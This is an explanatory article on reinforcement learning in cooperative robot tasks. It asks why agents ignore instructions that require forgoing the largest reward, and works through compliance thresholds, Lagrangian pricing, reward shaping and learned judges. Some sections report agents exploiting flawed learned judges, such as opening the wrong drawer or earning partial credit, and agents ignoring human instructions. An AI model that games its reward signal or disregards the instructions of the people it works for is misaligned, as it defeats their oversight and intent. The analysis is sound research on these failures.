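# Reward ambiguity in cooperative tasks: instructions that require giving up the largest reward

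## Cooperative tasks, rewards and instructions

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more of it. In a cooperative task, all the agents on a team receive the same reward. People may also want to give the team instructions while it works, and sometimes they ask for something that does not earn the most reward. Agents that have learned to collect a large reward often keep collecting it despite the instruction.

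Box Pushing, a standard test problem simulated on a grid, is a simple example of this. The grid holds two robots, two small boxes and a big box between the small ones. Boxes move only north, towards a goal area at the top. One robot can push a small box, but the big box moves only when both robots push it together. In the version used in *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Tan and Amato, 2022), the team earns 300 points for bringing the big box to the goal and 20 for a small one. It loses 10 whenever a robot hits the boundary or pushes the big box alone. An episode (one run of the task) ends when any box reaches the goal or after 100 time steps.

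The first delivery ends the episode, so the robots cannot deliver a small box and then go back for the big one. They can get at most 40 points from small boxes, and only if both arrive on the same step.

Now a person says "go to the small boxes". In *Robust Instruction Compliance in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) gave robots instructions like this in the middle of episodes. With ordinary training, the robots stuck with the big box. Their compliance, the share of instructions they carried out, was about 5%.

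The point values are a designer's choice, and designers have changed them. Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2020), in *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had used a milder scale for the same task:

| Event | 2020 version | 2022 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big box reaches the goal | +100 | +300 |
| Small box reaches the goal | +10 | +20 |
| Robot hits the boundary or pushes the big box alone | −5 | −10 |
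| Each time step | −0.1 | no charge |

The big box went from ten times the worth of a small one to fifteen times.

### Rewards, policies and values

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out the usual formal model. At each step, each agent acts only on its own observations, and the team receives one joint reward, R(s, a), which depends on the state, s, and the actions of all the agents, a. If one robot pushes the big box before its partner arrives, both lose 10, and the partner cannot tell from the reward alone which robot was at fault.

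Each robot also has only partial observation, meaning that its sensor shows only what is in the cell in front of it: nothing, the teammate, the boundary, a small box or the big box. A robot facing the big box cannot tell from that reading whether its teammate is ready in the next cell, so it does better to act on its whole history of actions and observations. A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it has observed, including any instruction.

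The narrow view and the shared penalty can keep robots away from the big box even without an instruction to leave it. When Xiao and colleagues had each robot learn separately, the pair settled for the two small boxes, because neither robot's estimates could account for penalties that the other had caused. A single controller with access to both robots' observations came close to the best possible score. Lin and colleagues later got separately learning robots to push the big box, with an average score of about 290 without instructions. Robots therefore have some difficulty learning to push the big box, which is the habit that an instruction has to overcome in this task.

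Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the 300 points are worth about 245 if the big box will arrive in 20 steps, and about 110 if it will arrive in 100. Two small boxes delivered immediately would bring 40, so no delay within the time limit makes them the better plan. With γ = 0.95, they could be the better plan, but only if the big box would arrive about 40 steps later than the small ones. The +300 is the dominant reward, meaning the largest single reward available in the task and one large enough to determine the best plan by itself.

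Robots cannot know the return (the total future reward from a situation) in advance, so they learn to predict it. This prediction is called a value estimate. If an agent always chooses the best action, the value of a situation equals, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, uses this relationship, known as Bellman's equation, to derive the standard learning rules.

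Those rules rely on bootstrapping. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains it as updating value estimates from other learned estimates, without waiting for the complete return. For an action that lasts τ steps and collects discounted reward r on the way, the update is

V(h) ← V(h) + α [ r + γ^τ V(h′) − V(h) ]

where h is the history before the action, h′ the history after it, and α a learning rate. Suppose a robot's estimate at the start of an episode is 100. It walks to the big box, which takes four steps and earns nothing, and reaches a situation that it values at 250. With γ = 0.99 the target is 0.99⁴ × 250, or about 240. With α = 0.1 the old estimate moves a tenth of the way there, from 100 to 114. The robot has not yet pushed anything. Its opinion of the starting position has risen purely on the strength of another opinion, and if the 250 is wrong, part of the error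 has now spread backwards.

The methods in the box-pushing experiments use two networks: a critic, which learns the value estimates, and an actor, which holds the policy. The bracketed quantity in the update measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. Training makes the action just taken more likely in that situation when this quantity is positive, and less likely when it is negative.

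In that example, walking to the big box was a macro-action, a single choice that lasts several time steps, in this case four. In Box Pushing, the robots can move to a chosen small box, move to the big box, or push, which means driving forward until something stops them. They can also turn left, turn right or stay, each for one step. Xiao and colleagues found that robots restricted to single-step movements learned little beyond wandering about, whereas with macro-actions the central controller could learn near-optimal play. The drawback is that robots start and finish macro-actions at different times, and an instruction can easily arrive while one of them is halfway across the grid.

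### How an instruction enters

An instruction becomes an extra input to the policy and changes the reward. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form for a single agent, in which the policy π(a | s, l) and the reward r(s, a, l) both depend on the instruction l as well as on the state s and the action a. Lin and colleagues do the same for a team. They use a fixed language model to turn the instruction into numbers, append these to each robot's observation, and give each class of instruction its own reward function. When no instruction is active, the team works on the base task, which in Box Pushing has the rewards in the table above.

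The instruction and the change in points are both necessary. If the robots receive the sentence "go to the small boxes" but the points stay the same, the sentence doesn't affect the return, and the best policy ignores it. If the points change but the robots never receive the sentence, the rewards shift for no reason they can observe, and the best they can do is follow the policy with the highest average return.

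In Xie and colleagues' formulation, one instruction applies for the whole episode. Lin and colleagues let instructions arrive at random times and interrupt the current macro-action. A robot might set out for the big box under the base reward, and the reward might change before it arrives. The bootstrapping update then combines value estimates for two different objectives, which causes problems of its own.

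### Three kinds of instruction

How hard an instruction is to learn depends a good deal on how it affects the rewards already in the task. The main examples come from the three environments that Lin and colleagues used: a warehouse, a kitchen and Box Pushing.

Some instructions change only the order in which a team collects its rewards. In the warehouse, a robot arm finds tools and passes them to mobile robots, which carry them to human workers. A worker may say "get me tool 2" when the robots were about to fetch another. In Xiao and colleagues' scoring, the team gets 100 points for delivering a correct tool, loses 20 if the worker has had to stop and wait for it, and loses 1 for every time step. The arm needs 6 steps to find a tool and 4 to pass it on, so switching tools at a bad moment loses the team about 10 points, and perhaps another 20 if a worker ends up waiting. The team can still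 earn the 100 points for each delivery.

Other instructions forbid a resource. In the kitchen, where agents prepare dishes together, a person may say "don't use the left cutting board", and the agents then lose about 50 points if they use it. In Xiao and colleagues' version of the kitchen, agents earn 200 points for a finished salad and lose 0.1 points per time step. There are two boards, and even a 20-step detour to the other one loses only 2 points, so agents score higher by following the instruction and can still finish the salad.

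The instruction to go to the small boxes belongs to neither group because it requires the robots to give up the dominant reward of 300 points. Reordering cannot save these points, since delivering a small box ends the episode, and there is no second big box to substitute. The robots get at most 40 points of base reward in exchange, so only the reward attached to the instruction can make obeying it worthwhile.

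The grammar of an instruction is a poor guide to whether following it means giving up the largest reward. In Box Pushing, "Don't push the box" is phrased as a prohibition, but it rules out the largest reward if "the box" means the big box. "Don't get the tomato" is phrased like the rule about the cutting board, but the salad in Xiao and colleagues' kitchen task needs a tomato, so the agents can't earn the 200 points while the ban lasts. They can still earn them later if the ban ends early enough for them to go back to the tomato.

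The difference between postponing and losing a reward also matters in Box Pushing, because Lin and colleagues word the instruction in two ways. They write "Go to small boxes" when they describe the task and "push the small boxes" when they discuss the results. A robot told to go to a small box can wait there until the instruction lapses and then return to the big box, so it may lose a few points to discounting. Pushing a small box to the goal ends the episode, so the robot loses nearly all the reward available in the base task. Lin and colleagues are describing this second case when they write of giving up the +300.

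### Reward ambiguity

Lin and colleagues say compliance was low in Box Pushing because their two comparison methods could not resolve "the reward ambiguity", a phrase they use once and do not define. In their case, reward ambiguity can be defined as the state of a learner whose training signal does not determine whether to follow the base reward or the instruction when the two diverge.

The phrase "reward ambiguity" has an older and broader use in work on learning rewards from human behaviour, where the learner never receives the reward and has to infer it. *Masked IRL* (2025) starts from the observation that many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether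 the distance is unimportant or the person forgot about it while busy keeping the cup level.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the ambiguity of a data source as the way it groups together reward functions that no amount of its data can distinguish. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the reward functions in each group lead to the same result.

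The parallel is inexact because robots in Box Pushing do receive their rewards, but the same idea applies. The base reward might always determine what the team should do, or an instruction might take priority while it is active. Episodes without instructions are consistent with both hypotheses. A request for a different tool in the warehouse distinguishes them only slightly, since either policy collects most of the same points, and a learner that has not worked out which hypothesis is right will do little damage. The hypotheses differ sharply when an instruction requires giving up 300 points. The learner then needs experience of what happens when the team obeys, but a team that always heads for the big box generates almost none.

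The term "reward ambiguity" does not apply when the rewards clearly favour disobeying. If the designers attach only 50 points to obeying and the robots could get 300 from the big box, robots that ignore the instruction are maximising the reward they were given. The problem is then that the reward for obeying is too small. An observer cannot tell from low compliance alone whether the reward was ambiguous or too small.

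Ambiguous wording is a separate problem, in which the agent does not know what the person meant. Xie and colleagues study this problem. Different sentences may name the same task, and similar sentences may name different tasks. To isolate the problem, they replaced sentences with arbitrary numbers, each assigned at random to one of ten goal positions on a grid, and trained an agent on 1,024 recorded random runs. With fewer than 16 numbers, the agent usually reached the right goal. Its success rate fell steeply as the count rose towards 512, which leaves an average of two recorded runs per number. Doubling the size of the network did not prevent this. The agent failed because it had too few examples to learn which number meant which place, not because there was a large reward elsewhere.

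*Masked IRL* uses unclear demonstrations and unclear instructions to clarify each other. This would not work in Box Pushing, where the instruction conflicts with the largest reward. The instruction, "Go to the small boxes", is already clear, and Lin and colleagues describe their method as concerned with control, not the grounding of language. When it is uncertain whether robots fail because of the wording or the conflict, one could remove the +300 reward, keep the instruction and its reward, and train them again. If the robots then go to the small boxes, they understood the instruction.

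## When giving up the large reward pays

If the robots go to the small boxes once the +300 is gone, the large reward was what kept them away. The next step is to work out how much the team must earn for obeying before giving up the 300 points becomes the better plan. It is simplest to treat the team as one decision-maker controlling both robots and leave aside whether each robot has its own reason to change course.

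Suppose an instruction to push the small boxes arrives at the start of an episode and stays active until the end. The designer adds a bonus b if the team obeys and subtracts a penalty p if it does not. Both amounts are illustrative, and neither is a setting from Lin and colleagues' experiment. Without discounting, the team earns 20 + b for delivering a small box and 300 − p for delivering the big one, so obeying pays only if

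b + p > 280.

With a bonus b of 200 and a penalty p of 50, the team would get 220 points for obeying the instruction and 250 for ignoring it. Only the sum of b and p affects this choice, so a designer can reach the threshold with a bonus, a penalty or both.

The threshold of 280 depends on a few assumptions. It drops to 260 if the team delivers both small boxes at once. If the robots only have to wait at a small box, and this delays the big box from step 20 to step 30, a bonus with a discounted value of 24 points at the start of the episode would make up for the delay with γ = 0.99.

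Robots that sometimes fail when they try to obey need a larger b + p. Suppose an attempt to obey succeeds with probability k, and a failed attempt earns nothing from the base task and still incurs the penalty. The condition becomes b + p > 300/k − 20. A team that succeeds half the time needs b + p above 580, and a team early in training may succeed much less often.

### The gain from listening

People do not give instructions in every episode. Let q be the fraction of episodes with an instruction. A team that listens delivers the big box in the other episodes and a small box in these, and averages

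(1 − q) × 300 + q(20 + b).

A team that always goes for the big box averages 300 − qp. The difference is the gain from listening, meaning the extra expected reward of the best policy that uses the instruction over the best policy that ignores it:

q(b + p − 280).

When q = 0.1 and b = p = 200, the listening team averages 292 points and the other team 280. The 12-point gain is 4% of the 300 points the big box is worth.

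A team that cannot tell which episodes are instructed can also go to the small boxes every time. It then averages 20 + qb, which beats 300 − qp only if q(b + p) > 280. With q = 0.1, b + p would have to exceed 2,800. Once q(b + p) exceeds 280, the small boxes are the best choice for a team that ignores instructions, and the gain from following instructions levels off at (1 − q) × 280. This is the extra reward a team gets by still fetching the big box in uninstructed episodes.

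| b + p | Gain if q = 0.1 | Gain if q = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 280 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 12 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 140 |
| 2,800 | 252 | 140 |
| 5,000 | 252 | 140 |

So an incentive to obey can exist and still be hard to learn from. In an instructed episode, a reward of 400 makes obeying better by 120 points. But until a learner can tell those episodes from the rest, it sees only an average difference of 12 points, which is no larger than a 4% error in its value estimate for the big box. Lin and colleagues' ordinary training method fell short by more than that even when nobody gave instructions. Its robots averaged 271 points in that case, compared with 290 for robots trained without any instructions.

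Designers can strengthen the signal by increasing the penalty for disobeying or by giving instructions more often during training. Lin and colleagues varied both in Box Pushing with the instruction "do not push any boxes", for which the break-even penalty is 300 because a team that obeys earns nothing. No combination they tried gave both high compliance and a high score on the base task.

The kitchen agents made the opposite mistake. After training with penalties for using forbidden resources, they avoided the tomato and the left cutting board even when no instruction was active. Their base score was about 4, compared with 152 for agents trained without instructions. This looks like the policy of always going to the small boxes, except that the kitchen agents received the instruction as input and could have done better by using it.

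### Three ways to pay for compliance

Adding a bonus or penalty is the easiest method to specify. If it exceeds the reward lost by obeying, the best policy follows the instruction. But the designer has to know this break-even amount, which depends on the base task. Under the milder 2020 scoring of Box Pushing, it was about 90, so a bonus of 150 would have been more than enough. Under the 2022 scoring, 150 is about half the break-even amount. If nobody has worked out the best plan for a task, the designer has to guess the break-even amount.

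Another option is to replace the base reward while an instruction is active. Lin and colleagues' formal model allows this because an instruction's reward function can leave out the 300 points. Obeying is then worthwhile whenever b + p is above zero, and the designer doesn't need to know anything about the base task. The gain from listening becomes q(b + p), as if the designer had added 280 points to the reward for obeying. This gain can still be tiny, such as 2 points when q = 0.1, a small box is worth its usual 20 points, and there is no penalty.

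Replacement also works less well when instructions expire, because the robots can still collect the large reward later. They can park beside the big box, wait for the base reward to return and then push. If the instruction expires in time for them to push with probability w, waiting is worth 300w on average, while delivering a small box earns b and ends the episode. With w = 0.5 and no penalty, b has to exceed 150 for delivering the small box to be worth more than waiting.

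The remaining approach is to state the compliance wanted and let training find the price. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process: maximise one reward, subject to a minimum on another. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard machinery. Adapted to instructed episodes in Box Pushing, with V₀ for the average base reward, V₁ for compliance and c for the target, the problem is

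maximise V₀(π) subject to V₁(π) ≥ c.

The usual method turns this into an ordinary reward by adding a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on compliance:

V₀(π) + λ(V₁(π) − c).

After each round of training, the price goes up if compliance fell short of the target and down if compliance exceeded it:

λ ← max(0, λ − η(V₁ − c)),

where η is a step size. Nobody has to know the figure of 280 in advance.

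Suppose the target is 90%, η is 100, and the team always learns the best policy for the current λ. λ starts at 0, and the team ignores every instruction while λ rises by 90 a round, to 90, 180, 270 and then 360. At 360, obeying is worth more than the big box, so the team obeys every time. Compliance is now above the target, so λ falls by 10 a round until it drops below 280. The team then ignores every instruction for one round, and λ returns to 360. The cycle repeats, with nine obedient rounds for every disobedient one.

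Average compliance is exactly 90%, but no single round's policy complies 90% of the time. Below 280 the team never obeys, above 280 it always does, and at 280 it has no preference. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this happens in other tasks too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. The right policy is to toss a fair coin at every choice. No fixed pair of prices makes this the only best policy, because each pair either sends the agent to one preferred region or makes all policies equally good.

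They guarantee only long-run behaviour. If λ keeps updating while the agent operates, average behaviour meets the constraint and the main reward comes close to the best possible, with a gap that shrinks with the step size. The policy at any one moment may still violate the constraint, so a designer cannot stop training at some round and deploy the result. Their remedy is to make λ an input to the policy and keep updating it in use. This is rather unsatisfying for instructions, because a person who gives one while the agent is disobeying is not helped by its good average behaviour.

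A target of 100% avoids the cycling in this toy case because the penalty rises above 280 and stays there. But the proof assumes that some policy can exceed the target by some margin, and no policy can exceed 100%. If the robots slip even occasionally, the penalty rises forever.

Slow learning also makes the penalty overshoot. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the policy improve gradually, the penalty passed break-even after about 382,000 rollouts (practice runs), but the policy switched only after about 390,000. The lag would be longer for a team that rarely tries the small boxes. If instructions appear in a tenth of episodes, a penalty above 2,800 would even make going to the small boxes every time better than always pushing the big one, which is the kitchen agents' mistake.

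*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) instead adds the running total of violations to the agent's state and penalises every episode that goes over the limit. This suits instructions better than a long-run average does, but the penalty still has to outweigh the 280 points.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Extra rewards have led to unintended behaviour in the past. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen's simplified version subtracts 1 point for every step and adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back therefore earn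 a net 1 point, so the agent can keep gaining points by repeating the pair forever.

The slides present the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had found. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward earned, so circling gains nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F, known as potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. It changes the value of taking action a in situation s from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in that situation, so the actions' ranking stays the same.

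Shaping therefore cannot make the robots follow the instruction. Suppose a designer tries to draw the robots to the small boxes by setting a potential of 300 for standing next to one while the instruction is active. The robots gain 300 points when they arrive and 20 when they push the box to the goal. Without discounting, the end state must have a potential of zero, so they lose the 300 when the episode ends. Their total is 20, against 300 for the big box, so the gap is still 280. A larger potential would increase the gain on arrival and the loss at the end by the same amount.

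Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward is sure to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. If the reward does not already favour compliance, a designer who wants it needs to add a reward that changes the best policy, which risks changing it in unwanted ways too.

Shaping can still help when the incentive is weak. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials built into its value estimates. Shaping could therefore act like a high starting estimate for the small boxes in instructed episodes. If b + p is 400, this could get the team to try them early and discover that obeying earns more reward. If b + p is 200, the team might try them just as early, but it would return to the big box as experience corrected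 the estimates.

### When a learned judge awards the bonus

So far, the team has received b exactly when it obeyed. On a simulated grid a few lines of code can check this. For a robot with a camera, designers increasingly leave the decision to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and scores how well the behaviour matches the instruction. Such judges often give credit for a near miss. If the judge awards a share m of the bonus for delivering the wrong box, the break-even condition becomes

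(1 − m)b + p > 280.

With m = 0.5 and no penalty, the bonus has to be 560. With m close to 1, hardly any bonus is large enough.

Partial credit can do harm even without a competing reward. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, trained agents on three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. Their baseline agent got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To this they added rewards for following written directions, using either a learned judge or a simulated one whose errors they could control. The area under the learning curve is higher when an agent starts winning earlier.

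| Reward for following directions | Area under curve | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Simulated judge, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated judge, half credit for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Simulated judge, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned judge | 0.069 | 16.7% |

In one room the last direction was to walk left to the door. With a judge that ignored the order of the directions, the agent kept walking to the door without the key that opens it. Huang and colleagues had framed their language reward as potential-based shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, but the agents took far longer to find that policy or never found it. The directions did help agents that had no exploration bonus, which otherwise failed in every room. Because the directions led towards the game's own goal, the experiment shows the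 effect of a noisy judge when instruction and reward don't conflict.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines which reward errors do the most damage. Across three games, agents with rewards from vision-language models scored 41% and 49% below an agent with only an exploration bonus. Tests with deliberately flawed judges showed that withholding some deserved rewards did less damage than giving small undeserved ones. Part of the problem was that the judges compared behaviour with instructions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" score as similar because they share most of their words. Scores also stayed high when "do not" was added to the start of an instruction, so a judge given "Don't push the box" might reward an agent for pushing it.

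The remedy was to give the reward only once, only above a high confidence threshold, and to reduce it for instructions that the judge marked as fulfilled suspiciously often. One agent's score tripled in a navigation game but fell by 15% in a survival game.

Later judges are better, and the case against partial credit has weakened. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained judges on videos of real robots, including successful episodes that they had cut short or paired with the wrong instruction. In simulated tests, robots learned faster from a judge that scored progress from 1 to 5 than from one that reported only success or failure. Robots also performed better when their judges were more accurate (correlation 0.83). These results probably conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Lee and colleagues gave one score per episode to robots that had already learned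 from demonstrations, whereas the agents in Montezuma's Revenge started untrained and could collect undeserved rewards along the way.

Undeserved rewards remain common, though. *VLAW* (2026) found that a judge overestimated success when it had to answer yes or no, so it counted a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports that judges often declare success too early, and uses a few demonstrations to adjust the judge's instructions.

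The wording of a goal also affects how judges score it. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) scored the same robot videos under different phrasings of one goal. When they reworded actions as end states, or end states as actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated 61% of the videos a failure under one phrasing and a success under another. The two judges from Lee and colleagues did so for 9% and 11% of the videos.

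In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the closest parallel to the big box. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it on scores from Robometer, a trained judge model. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the robot on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, which was within the margin of error.

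Robometer had looked reliable beforehand, because it separated successes from failures well overall. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, and these are easy to mark down. Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong drawers 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a new policy close to the old one:

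new probability of an episode ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the judge's score and a smaller β means stronger training. Under weak training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the outcomes it can replace. Wrong drawers scored well above the typical attempt, so they multiplied along with the successes.

The rule needs only the untrained robot's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could use it to predict the effect of training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and could pick up a decoy by mistake. The rule flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The predictions held in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions came before training. Applying the rule takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared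 with 5,040 for a training run, though someone has to label the cases involving the wrong object.

A team that is told to push the small boxes but delivers the big one makes the same kind of error, and it also earns 300 points. If a judge scored the small and big boxes the way Robometer scored the right and wrong drawers, m would be about 0.95. Without a penalty, the bonus for obeying would then have to be nearly 6,000 points.

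Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated episode, they put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. The average score for wrong drawers fell from 0.61 to 0.19, and training no longer measurably increased how often the robot opened them. On real hardware, robots trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials, against 24% for those trained on the original scores. In Box Pushing, the equivalent would be to return the big box to its starting position before scoring. With the drawer task's new average scores, the bonus would have to be about 410 points. Even with a perfect judge, it would have to be at least 280, because the base task would still give 300 for the big box.

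## How learners come to ignore instructions

A combined bonus and penalty above 280 points makes obeying the better plan, but a team gains from this only if it reacts to the instruction. Lin and colleagues warn that agents may learn to ignore instructions that are a poor choice under the base reward. An agent treats an instruction as noise when its action probabilities are the same whatever the instruction is:

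π(a | s, l) = π(a | s) for every instruction l.

Compliance does not measure whether robots ignore an instruction. Robots that ignore it completely have 5% compliance if they go to a small box in 5% of episodes, instructed or not, and 100% compliance if they always go to one.

### Measuring whether an agent listens

The standard measure is conditional mutual information. It builds on entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about an outcome in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a certainty. For an action a, an instruction l and a situation s,

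I(a; l | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, l).

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the agent's action when they know only the situation. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the instruction. The difference is zero exactly when the agent ignores the instruction.

Suppose half of all Box Pushing episodes contain the instruction to go to the small boxes, and the robots always choose the big box in the other half. If they obey every time, the mutual information between the instruction and their choice is 1 bit. If they obey 5% of the time, it is about 0.025 bits. The figure also depends on how often people give instructions, so perfect obedience yields only 0.47 bits when a tenth of episodes contain one. Because any reaction to the instruction counts, robots that reliably did the opposite would score as well as obedient ones, so a designer also needs to know how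 often the robots comply.

A related measure, the causal influence of communication, comes from research on agents that send each other messages. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the listener's action probabilities given its full history, x, with those given the same history without the messages, x′:

CIC = D( π(a | x) ‖ π(a | x′) ).

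D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Its average over messages is again a mutual information. Earlier versions used only the latest message, whereas this one uses all messages so far, so it also detects an agent that acts on a message from ten steps earlier. Eccles and colleagues estimate the second distribution by feeding the network zeros in place of the messages and training it to predict the listener's usual choices.

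### When ignoring a message is the best choice

In these experiments, a speaker and a listener share a reward but learn separately, and their symbols mean nothing at first. If the speaker sends random symbols and the listener ignores them, neither can gain by changing alone. Eccles and colleagues argue that when the task has a single best policy without messages, the listener also does best to ignore any messages that are close enough to random, so a slight pattern in the symbols isn't enough to start communication.

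For example, suppose a prize is behind a red door 60% of the time and a blue door 40% of the time. Without messages, the listener should always choose red. Now the speaker starts to give hints that are correct 55% of the time. When the hint is "blue", the chance that the prize is behind the blue door is

(0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) ≈ 0.45,

so red is still the better choice. The hints have to be correct more than 60% of the time before the listener gains anything at all. Until then the speaker has no effect on the outcome and so no reason to become more accurate. Designers often add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, which pushes the speaker further towards noise. If the prize were equally likely to be behind either door, any accuracy above 50% would help.

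To track this during training, Eccles and colleagues calculate what the listener could gain:

listener power = reward of the best listener with the current messages − reward of the best listener without messages.

This is the gain from listening when the speaker's messages are still changing. Similarly, speaker power is how much better the best speaker would do than a random one, given the current listener.

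To fix this, they reward the listener for reacting to messages. They add a training term that grows with the difference between the listener's action probabilities with and without messages, Σ |π(a | x) − π(a | x′)|. A second term rewards the speaker for sending different messages in different situations. They acknowledge that most ways of reacting to a message are harmful, but they only want the channel to be used, because a speaker whose symbols have some effect can learn to use them well.

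Two tasks tested this. In the first, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees the symbol and a different digit and has to name the sum of the two digits. Both earn 1 point if the answer is correct. If the listener guesses without using the symbol, each earns about 0.1 points on average.

In the second task, Treasure Hunt, one agent can see treasure at the bottom of four tunnels but cannot reach it, while the other can reach it but has to search for it. They earn a point for each treasure they collect, and another treasure then appears in a random tunnel. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored above 13, the highest score in 50 runs without communication.

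| Added training term | Successful runs, digits | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt | Average reward, Treasure Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listener reacts to messages | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Speaker varies its messages | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The order of events in the digit task fits their explanation. Speaker power rose before listener power when they rewarded the listener for reacting, and after it when they rewarded the speaker for varying its messages. Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, as earlier researchers had done, produced no successful runs.

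The digit task is not a very good test of the argument about a single best policy, because the ten possible sums are about equally likely and even a faint hint would help the listener. Communication still never started without the added terms, which suggests that a weak learning signal alone can prevent it.

In Treasure Hunt, most of the agents' languages were crude. In a typical successful run, the speaker reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, and its main symbol for "yes" was right about 75% of the time. To check that the listener was using the symbol, Eccles and colleagues replaced all the speaker's messages with it. The listener then reached that tunnel in about 36 steps, compared with 101 when it received the speaker's own messages.

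### How human instructions differ

The analogy with human instructions is limited because a person's words have a meaning from the start. "Go to the small boxes" refers to the same boxes in every training episode, and the simulator changes the reward whenever the sentence appears. Listener power is therefore at its full value from the first episode, and the speaker needs no training.

The listener still has to learn what the sentence means for its rewards. Until it does, the sentence is no more useful to it than a random symbol, and the large default reward matters in the same way as the red door. With b + p at 400, obeying gains the team 120 points when there is an instruction and loses it 280 when there isn't. If a robot's network cannot yet reliably tell the two cases apart, the robot should go to the small boxes only when the probability of an instruction is above 70%.

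Rewarding reactions would also help less with a human speaker. In the digit task, the speaker can adapt to whatever the listener does with a symbol, but a person will not redefine "small boxes" to suit a robot. A robot that spun in circles whenever it heard the instruction would earn the same reaction bonus as one that went to the right place. The bonus might get the robots to try something new, but they would need a reward for compliance to learn which reaction is correct.

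### Robots trained on demonstrations

Robots can also learn to ignore instructions without any reward. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. Its training data are recordings of people operating a robot, each with a sentence describing the task. Training makes the recorded actions more probable by minimising the average of −log π(a | s, l), where s is now the scene in the camera image.

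Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, show why this gives a model little reason to read the sentence. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can be written in two ways:

I(a; l | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, l) = H(l | s) − H(l | s, a).

The last term cannot be negative, which gives the bound

I(a; l | s) ≤ H(l | s).

The lowest loss a model can reach is H(a | s, l) if it uses the instruction and H(a | s) if it uses only the scene. The difference is the mutual information between the action and the instruction given the scene, so ignoring the instruction raises the lowest reachable loss by at most H(l | s), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene.

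This uncertainty is often small. If every recording in a particular kitchen shows someone putting a bowl in a drawer, the uncertainty is zero. If 5% show them putting the bowl on the stove instead, it is 0.29 bits. Ten equally common tasks would make it 3.3 bits, but if only one scene in a hundred had ten tasks and the others had one each, the average would be 0.03 bits. A reward-trained team faces the same difficulty when instructions are rare.

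Each recording also contains many images but only one sentence. Once the arm is moving towards the stove, the image is enough to identify the task, so even in an ambiguous kitchen the sentence is mainly useful in the first few moments.

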